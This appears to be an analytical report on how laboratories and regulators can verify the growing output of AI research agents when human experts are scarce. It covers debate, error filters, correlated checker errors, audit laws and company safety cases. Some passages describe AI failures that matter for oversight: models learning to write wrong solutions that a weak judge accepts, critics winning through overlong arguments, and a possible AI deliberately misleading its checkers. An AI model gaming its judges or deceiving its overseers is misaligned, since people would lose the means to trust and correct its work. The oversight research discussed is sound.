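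Those records might also be poor training material. People approved about half of all changes without a comment, so those records include no reason for the verdict, and some of the reviewers may have barely looked. A model trained on ICML's reviews would partly learn from other models. The curse should therefore be strongest where experts check carefully and write down their reasons, and weakest where they are overloaded.

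Machines trained on experts' verdicts could make up for a shortage of experts. But if firms stop training beginners before those machines are reliable, they may have too few people left who can tell when a machine's verdict is wrong.

### Four ways to handle the shortfall

When the laboratory produces 240 results a week, its five checkers can inspect only 50 of them. The laboratory can respond in four main ways, which it can combine.

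| Response | What the five checkers do | What the laboratory gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ration | Check all 50 results from a smaller program | The 190 experiments it does not run |
| Sample | Check 50 results picked at random | A check on most individual results |
| Rank | Check the 50 that seem to matter most | Protection against faults in low-ranked results |
| Accept debt | Check results when a decision depends on them | Certainty about everything else |

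Rationing is the most common response in public research. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. The Insider reports that papers moderators decline also count toward the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. A group of five could therefore still post ten papers a month. Authors also risk a year's suspension if their papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

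ICLR allows each author at most 20 submissions, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. ICLR says papers over either limit face random rejection, so the limits may remove good papers along with bad ones. They would also have removed few papers in 2026, when fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20. About 20% of submissions that year had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several, so the one-paper limit would have cut submissions by at most 8%. Total submissions grew by 68% that year. ICLR expected many more papers without a qualified reviewer in 2027, which would make the limit more effective. Its organizers acknowledge researchers may get around it by adding a qualified reviewer who did none of the work.

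A laboratory can ration expert checking more precisely, because it controls its own agents and can decide which experiments to skip. But skipping experiments means losing some of the easy exploration it wanted agents for, and its competitors may not show the same restraint.

However fast output grows, checkers can keep a random sample small enough to check in the time they have. Checking fifty results picked at random can show roughly how often the agents are wrong, and the next section examines how much a sample can prove. But if a faulty experiment is among the 190 that nobody checked, the sample cannot reveal which one it is.

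Ranking directs checkers to particular results, but someone has to sort the results first. Reviewers used to treat length and clear prose as signs of effort, but Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that these signs no longer separate good papers from bad. Whoever produces the results can also leave the sorting to everyone else. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts, Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that the list was a disorganized mess and finding anything in it would take forever. Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that going through every new paper each day had become impossible without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones. If an AI tool picks the papers, it is already judging their value, and no person will see most of the papers it leaves out.

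Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a formula for choosing what to check:

*priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × gain ÷ cost*

Fit is how well the checker's expertise suits the claim, and value depends on the consequences of the claim being true or false. Neglect is how little attention the claim has received. Independence is lower if the checker shares a laboratory, a model or code with the people who made the claim. Gain is how much a check of a given depth would add to what people already know. If only uncertainty, value and cost differ, a laboratory might get the following ranking, which uses invented numbers.

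| Result | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Hours to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1.2-point gain from a new recipe | 40% | 5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| A safety test before a release | 5% | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| A routine speed measurement | 2% | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The recipe comes first here. But if the safety test is really 15% likely to be wrong, its priority rises to 1.5 and it should come first. The ranking therefore depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, which agents may not be able to supply, since models judged their own runs badly in the tests on reproducing papers. Zong and Zhang offer the formula as a starting point and have not tested it.

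Their proposal would also help with the problem that ICML exposed, because it records how thorough each check was. The scale runs from noting that a paper is relevant, through checking a single claim and running the code, to replicating the result independently and using it successfully. A laboratory that kept such records could no longer count a silent approval the same as a two-hour audit.

Accepting results without checking them creates verification debt, the checking still needed before anyone can rely on them. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that the debt begins only when people build on an unchecked result. An agent can report 240 results a week without creating any debt, as long as everyone treats them as provisional. The laboratory then sets decision gates, points where it must either check the results that the next step depends on or have a named person accept the remaining risk.

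When a laboratory produces results faster than its checkers can check them, gates can bring the required checking back within their capacity. Suppose 15 of the 240 results go into the next training recipe. Checking all 15 takes 30 hours, well within the five checkers' 100 hours. If the laboratory skips those checks and each result is 95% likely to be right, with independent errors, the chance that all 15 are right is only 46%.

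The method works only if the laboratory knows which results a decision depends on. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that AI agents help maintain a map of claims, assumptions and tests, so that a correction to one prompts a review of everything that depends on it. People would still have to confirm that the map is right. He et al. similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may go in without human approval, rather than deciding under the pressure of work.

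When an agent wrongly reports that an idea failed, the laboratory drops the idea and builds nothing on the result, so no later decision prompts anyone to check it. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions gave up ideas after small, weak experiments, which suggests that mistakes like this could be common. To find them, the five checkers would have to spend some of their remaining 70 hours on results that nobody plans to use.

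## Can people oversee results they could not check unaided?

Decision gates limit how much the five checkers have to read, but they rely on an expert being able to tell whether a result is right after spending two hours on it. That becomes less likely as agents take on harder problems and AI systems do most of the first reading. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods replace a question that a person cannot answer, such as whether a long proof is correct, with a narrower one that the person can.

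### Results that no experiment can settle

How much people need such methods depends on how they could find out that a result is wrong. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research on that basis. In "number go up" work, people only have to ask whether a measurement improved, as when an agent reports a gain of 1.2 points. Normal science, which for him includes mathematics, raises fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good or which explanation fits the data. Researchers can still answer many of them by running another experiment or checking the proof. In conceptual research, they can't settle questions this way, so they have to reach a view by thinking and arguing, then act on it before seeing whether it was right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the long-term future and some political debates.

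The label "conceptual research" describes how people evaluate the work, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so it isn't conceptual research in this sense. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one on conceptual questions, where disagreements tend to persist.

Safety research includes both experimental and conceptual questions. An experiment can test whether a training method makes a small model lie less. But nobody can safely test whether a far more capable model will behave well when it could do serious harm, so inferring this from good behavior in experiments on small models is closer to a conceptual question. A wrong judgment may therefore not show up in any measurement until people have relied on it. Carlsmith notes that in work on making models more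 capable, a mistake may waste a training run, and the team tries again. If the argument that a model is safe is mistaken, the team may not get another try.

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He thinks most of the safety research needed in the near term is empirical and that agents could do much of it, including experiments on oversight itself. For example, researchers could give physicists from other fields an AI system that is good at string theory and test whether an oversight method leads them to results that string theorists have already confirmed. Those results would have to be absent from the system's training data.

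In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even apparently empirical tasks involve many judgment calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people rarely make, which reviewers may not think to look for. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file's name, so the model can tell that it is being tested.

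People who can't judge a result can still look at how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can ask who wrote and reviewed it. For an AI system, Carlsmith suggests training it on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well on those, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to check. He doubts that helping people judge results directly will always be enough. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI systems broke it into steps and debated each one, and string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory.

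### Letting an AI system look for the error

It is easier to confirm one particular error than to confirm that a long argument has none. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, apply this idea to AI checkers. Their system, OSVerify, screens solutions to hard problems before experts read them:

1. A proposer (an AI model) reads the whole solution, then splits it into halves and quarters. It looks for errors in the whole and in each part.
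2. A validator, which can run on the same model, takes one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and repeats the judgment 16 times.
3. The share of "serious" verdicts becomes the error's score, and the solution takes the score of its worst error.
4. The system rejects every solution whose score reaches a threshold. Experts read the others.

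The verification is one-sided because rejecting a valid solution and accepting an invalid one count differently. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so the laboratory first limits the share of them the filter may reject, for instance to 5%. Within that limit, the filter should reject as many invalid solutions as it can.

Splitting the job helped because the model was much better at judging a specific error than a whole solution. It scored a flawed solution to a research-level mathematics problem as worse than a sound one 68% of the time. When it compared two proposed errors, only one of them serious, it ranked them correctly 90% of the time.

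Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler filter that asks a model 16 times whether the whole solution is right and counts the votes. At the rejection rates they measured on research-level problems, a set of 1,000 solutions with ten valid ones would give the following workload.

| Filter, allowed to lose 5% of valid solutions | Invalid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions left for experts | Solutions read for each valid one |
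|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 990 | 100 |
| Votes on the whole solution | 35.9% | 635 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 416 | 45 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 373 | 40 |

Across three benchmarks, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer after training. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. They also chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on, so a laboratory, which would have to set its threshold beforehand, might do somewhat worse.

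The filter gives a solution with no proposed error a score of zero and passes it, so a pass means only that the search found nothing serious. In the example, 416 invalid solutions still reach the experts, who have to find without help the errors that the AI system overlooked or dismissed. The method therefore saves a lot of expert time but doesn't help experts recognize errors they would otherwise miss.

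People can also judge the proposed errors themselves instead of leaving that to the validator. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the corrections. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that had been missed by people and by 12 rounds of AI review, including reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of GPT-6 Astra. These cases show that pointing experts to an error can work at the frontier of a field, but they don't show how many errors remain.

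For ordinary experiments, the proposer would also need the code and logs, because AI reviewers that see only the write-up tend to miss what it leaves out.

### Debate and critique

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which one is right. Supporters hope that the truth has an advantage because a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They also hope to train AI systems by rewarding the debater that wins.

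The newest test with people gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants from an online panel. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

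| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges who read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The 16-point gain probably overstates what they learned, because people who start below 50% on a two-way choice would rise to about 50% just by guessing again. After the sessions, the debate group was about nine points ahead of the group with a single adviser, but with roughly 100 people per experiment, that gap could be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that judges were more often right when they were confident. Overall, 61% of debate judgments were correct, but the figure was 75% for the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A laboratory could act on the confident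 verdicts and send the other cases to someone else.

Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a warning against having weaker models judge stronger ones without people. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI judges because they could already answer most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve.

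Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that adding a critic helped with some pairings of models and not others, which is one reason the results are so mixed. They used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when only the proposer spoke, while rejecting right answers about as often. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

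The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through that input. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few, but testing the critic's claims probably matters for human judges as well. People can use a critique they couldn't have written if it leads to something they can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points for the judge to verify, though conceptual questions may not contain any such points.

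Debate can also go wrong when developers train on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. The same model reached 77.3% when its solutions were scored against an answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

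To get this result, Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. They think that training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They could see the problem because the mathematics problems had known answers. If a person had been judging a conceptual question, the longer critiques might have seemed better.

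Outside debate, AI assistance works well when it shows people where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court cases in which the person being sued has not responded, so a reviewer has to check that the other side's documents meet a list of requirements. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by more than a quarter. However, these reviewers could have done the job alone, and the evidence they needed was in the documents.

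People do worse when they have to catch the AI checker's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors researchers planted in its ratings and objected to 10% of its correct ones. They changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI judge was wrong and 17% when it was right, so its verdicts did little to worsen or improve those ratings.

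### Four decisions that stay with people

People who cannot judge the work itself can still decide what it was supposed to show. The framework in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (November 2026) reserves four such decisions for a person. Eigner and colleagues designed it around the problem that a formal proof can prove a different statement from the one intended. They extend this concern to every tool, since a statistical script can also answer a different question from the one the researcher asked.

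Their small test, on October 21, 2026, included the claim that the largest value of *x·e⁻ˣ*, for *x* from zero upward, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The person could have specified which was meant when setting the claims, the first of the four decisions, but the input left it open. The software therefore tested both readings, refuting the exact one and proving the rounded one, and left the person to choose between them. The software also puts each tool's version of the claim back into plain words so the person can compare it with the original. If the auditor later finds a mismatch between the claim and a check, the person can repeat the check, accept it with a label, change the claim or give up.

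Someone who couldn't find the maximum could still choose between the two readings. The laboratory equivalent would be deciding whether "improves reasoning" means a higher score on one test or on several. The auditor can also change one assumption at a time and rerun the check. If the check still passes after a change to an assumption that should matter, it didn't depend on that assumption.

The evidence for the framework is thin. Eigner and colleagues ran the tools on two claims but did not carry out the audit, and they have not measured how many mismatches the framework finds or how much time it takes. The same AI system wrote the claim in each tool's language and translated the versions back. If it misread the claim in the same way every time, the tools would agree and the record would show no mismatches, so only a person who knew what the claim meant would notice the error.

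### When checkers miss the same flaws

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. If their errors coincide, 20% of flaws still get through. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they coincide:

*share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

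Here *m* is the share that each checker misses and *r* is the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Flaws that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.21 | 74 |
| 0.56 | 130 |
| 1 | 200 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI models picked the better of two answers. The errors of ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had an average correlation of 0.21. By a standard formula, those ten supply about as much evidence as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. Errors in checking experiments may overlap more or less than errors on this task.

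The best models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using checkers from different companies didn't help in this test, since errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among several Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an older study, did find more overlap among models from the same developer. Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so checkers may share more mistakes as they improve.

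Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models, because the weak models were wrong too often for their independence to make up for it.

Results are similar on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

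The lower figure for people suggests that a panel of them is worth more than its accuracy alone implies. But people who read the same AI critique may lose some of their independence. In a tiny trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence from one paper, but a laboratory could easily guard against the effect by having people record a verdict before they see the AI system's.

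Shared errors also affect how a laboratory combines its evidence that a model is safe, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues stress. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about once in 3,000 tries. But suppose all five depend on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the model passes every test whenever the assumption is wrong, its chance of passing all five is about 10%. A person who reviewed the tests one at a time might miss this problem, because each test could be sound by its own standards.

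### What a clean sample can prove

If an auditor examines a random sample of 60 results and finds no flaws, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all results are flawed. If 5% were flawed, a sample of 60 would contain no flaws only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). This 5% limit hardly depends on how many results the agents produce, but lowering it requires checking many more results.

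| Results in a clean sample | Flaw rate is below (95% confidence) | Weeks for the five checkers, at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |

These limits hold only for flaws that the auditor can recognize. If auditors catch 44% of flaws, as the experts did with the planted errors in *EduPanel*, the true flaw rate could be as high as 11% even after 60 clean results. If they catch only one flaw in ten, it could be nearly 50%. The laboratory can estimate its auditors' catch rate by slipping results with known flaws into the sample, but the estimate covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. An AI system may also mislead its checkers on purpose, and then a clean sample is much weaker evidence than these calculations imply.

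A small sample will also usually miss rare, serious flaws. If one result in 1,000 has such a flaw, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including one. At 240 results a week, the laboratory would produce about 12 flawed results a year. The five checkers, sampling 50 results a week, would see two or three of them and might not recognize the flaws. The 5% limit also gives a harmless slip in a speed measurement the same weight as a safety test that wrongly clears a dangerous model. Sampling is therefore reasonable for the 225 results a week on which little depends, but the 15 that go into the next training recipe, and any test that decides whether a model is safe to release, need individual checks.

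## What do audit laws and company commitments ask of human checkers?

A laboratory's managers usually decide who checks each safety test. During 2026, two states and several AI companies made plans to involve other people, including outside auditors and senior staff who can stop a training run. All these plans need people who can tell a sound safety test from a faulty one. Only OpenAI's plan stops the work when nobody responds in time.

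### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit rules cover companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

California enacted two laws on September 9. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry for anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law. The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and on the copies of the California laws in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

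| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An outside auditor with experience of hiring frontier-safety experts | Organizations that the state designates | Any auditor on the state registry |
| What they see | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | No right of access | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Only if a developer chooses | No schedule of its own |
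| May AI do the work? | No rule, but a lead auditor signs | No rule, but applicants must describe their technologies and methods | No rule, but the auditor signs |

Under the Illinois act, an auditor examines whether the company followed its published safety framework and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to rerun any experiment. The audit comes closest to judging evidence when it checks compliance with the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a safety test did not support the company's claim could report a breach, though the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

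A yearly audit can cover only a small part of what agents produce. A laboratory with 240 results a week has 12,480 a year. At two hours each, auditors with 1,000 hours could recheck about 500 of them, or 4%. If the length of task that agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, then by the first audits in January 2028 they will handle tasks about 23 times as long as they did when Pritzker signed the bill.

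The Illinois act has no provision for a shortage of auditors, so a company that cannot find a qualified one could face the same penalty as a company that refuses to look. Levi and colleagues put that penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Publicity may put more pressure on companies than the fine does, because they must publish a redacted copy of each audit report.

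The California laws do more to create a supply of auditors, but they don't require any developer to hire one. Senator McNerney wrote SB 813, and his office describes it as a voluntary framework. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating auditors. Developers have some reason to take part, since a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as groundwork for audit requirements that California may add later.

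The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, said there were no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage poor audits and breed distrust, Citizen Portal reports. Her point about standards is fair today, but the registry does not open until 2029, and auditors will have to explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. Those explanations would help anyone trying to write a standard.

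Independence rules also shrink the pool of auditors. From 2029, a California auditor may not assign anyone who held a job with material responsibility for the audited work during the previous year. The people who best understand a laboratory's experiments have often just left it. A year's wait seems reasonable to protect independence, but it matters more if only a few dozen people can do the job.

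An auditor in either state could have an AI system read all the logs and have a person sign the report. In Illinois the report must describe the audit's methods, so readers might learn that an AI system had read the logs.

### What the companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that never found an auditor would be breaking its commitment without breaking the law.

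Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can look at an experiment in progress and ask the people running it about choices that the write-up leaves out.

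METR spent eleven weeks on its examination at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how much expert time this work takes. At that pace, one team doing examinations back to back would finish fewer than five a year, too few to visit each of the accord's six signatories once.

OpenAI's third commitment concerns safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

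A Chinese news report, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

1. The training team documents how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
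4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to test its claims.
5. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected training.

AI systems would do much of the underlying checking. Agents look for faulty training tasks that a model could exploit, and people also review some of the data. Monitoring is mostly automatic too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. People get involved when an alert looks like a serious security violation, and they should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about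 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

Under the September guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A shortage of checkers would therefore delay training rather than let an alert go unexamined. If each alert takes 30 minutes to resolve, one person can clear 16 in an eight-hour shift, and a seventeenth alert may pause the run. That gives OpenAI a good reason to hire more checkers, but it also gives a tired employee a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. The people who hold the vetoes also work for OpenAI, and some of them want the run to succeed.

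OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company acknowledges that this slows releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

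The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. He was unsure that OpenAI's safety cases would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would put the company far ahead of current practice. A standards body could give outside auditors standards to audit against, though the companies they audit would be writing them.

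### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of one section of an Anthropic report shows what competent outsiders can catch. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Claude did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

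METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what the reviewers saw. Besides public test results, they had a confidential document with the survey's questions, an internal review of the report and some data on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From an earlier review, they also had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that the public version leaves out.

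The survey's most serious fault was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have ticked it, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording and follow-up could also have lowered the answers. One of its tables asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a miscount, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The updated review dropped the point because METR expected Anthropic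 to correct the report.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up AI progress without it. METR's example was a company whose AI systems do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people choose the overall direction. By that argument, the danger would remain even if people kept choosing the direction.

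METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Claude and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

An AI reviewer with the same files might well have noticed the crude answer scale, which was visible in the text. The missing answer would have been harder to catch. METR found it only through correspondence with Anthropic, and AI reviewers are weak at noticing what a document leaves out. Finding the gap in the reasoning took knowledge of how AI research speeds up.

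Outside checking can also be slow. The review began on March 6, and METR published it nine weeks later, on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR also lacked the expertise to judge whether automated AI research gives early warning of danger in other fields, such as biology. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a review but not veto it.

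One good review also does not guarantee another. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### A measure that Claude rated

According to an automation index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

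A constant error in the ratings cannot explain most of that rise. If the rating model wrongly counted 8% of the other tasks as led by Claude, a reported 26% would mean a true share of about 20%. But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 8% in February, when the index showed under 1%. For errors to explain most of the rise, the error rate must have grown over those six months. That could have happened, for instance, if newer agents write more confident summaries of their work or if a newer model did the rating. Guo's tests on conference papers showed how far a change of model can shift the verdicts.

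Outside raters could test the index by classifying 200 randomly chosen tasks. If they also got 26%, the margin of error would be about six points either way. At an hour per task, the test would take only 200 hours of work, though the raters would need to see confidential research logs.

From 2029, a California auditor may not evaluate a system that the auditor helped design, but no such rule applies to statistics that a company chooses to publish. That would matter if governments began to act on those statistics. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June for mandatory outside tests of how far AI can automate research, along with tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If governments used a share like Anthropic's to decide when those tests applied, the company's own models would influence when outsiders could check them.

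### Four ways to get more checking

**Funding human checkers.** A laboratory that trains a good checker pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public or to a rival that hires the checker away, which is the usual argument for public money. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, the 48 checkers that the example laboratory needs after a year would cost about $19 million a year, and the 384 it needs after two years about $154 million. Governments could afford that. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency recover the costs of running the state's act from large developers, and a similar fee could pay for training. But more money would not shorten the years it takes to turn a beginner into an expert, and public salaries would have to compete with those of AI companies.

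**Certifying AI checkers.** A regulator could require an AI checker to pass a test before auditors rely on it. To be 95% confident that a checker catches at least 90% of one kind of flaw, testers would need to see it catch 29 out of 29 planted flaws. Testing for ten kinds would take 290 planted flaws, plus sound cases to count false alarms. The testers would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed and keep the cases secret so that nobody trained on them. Experts would have to write and confirm the cases, and these experts are scarce, though certification would need far fewer of them than checking every result would. Passing the test would give little assurance about flaws that nobody thought to plant.

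Both Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor. A stricter system would have a public agency assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Developers would then have less control over who saw their secrets, and auditors would spend time learning how each company works. Auditors' tools need to be independent too, because auditors who all rely on the same AI model will probably miss the same flaws. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) commits the company to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements and to supporting state laws in the meantime.

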